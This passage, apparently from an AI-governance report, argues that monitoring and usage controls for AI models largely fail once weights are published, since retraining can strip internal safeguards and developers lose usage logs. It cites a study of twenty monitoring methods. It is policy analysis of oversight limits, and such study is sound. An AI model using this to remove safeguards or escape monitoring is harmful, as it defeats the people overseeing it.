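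None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then copy the model and run it privately. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found working commercial technology for fifteen of them. But those ratings come from large companies that host models for their customers. The controls weaken when people run a model on their own machines, and further training can remove the safeguards inside it, though controls outside the model, such as a platform's rules, can survive.

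The developer of an open model also loses the usage logs, and with them most safety signals and the denominator needed to calculate rates of harm. The decision to release the model is therefore the most important limit on it. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, study several months of field data, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The developer would still learn little from those data about what people could do with the model after retraining it.
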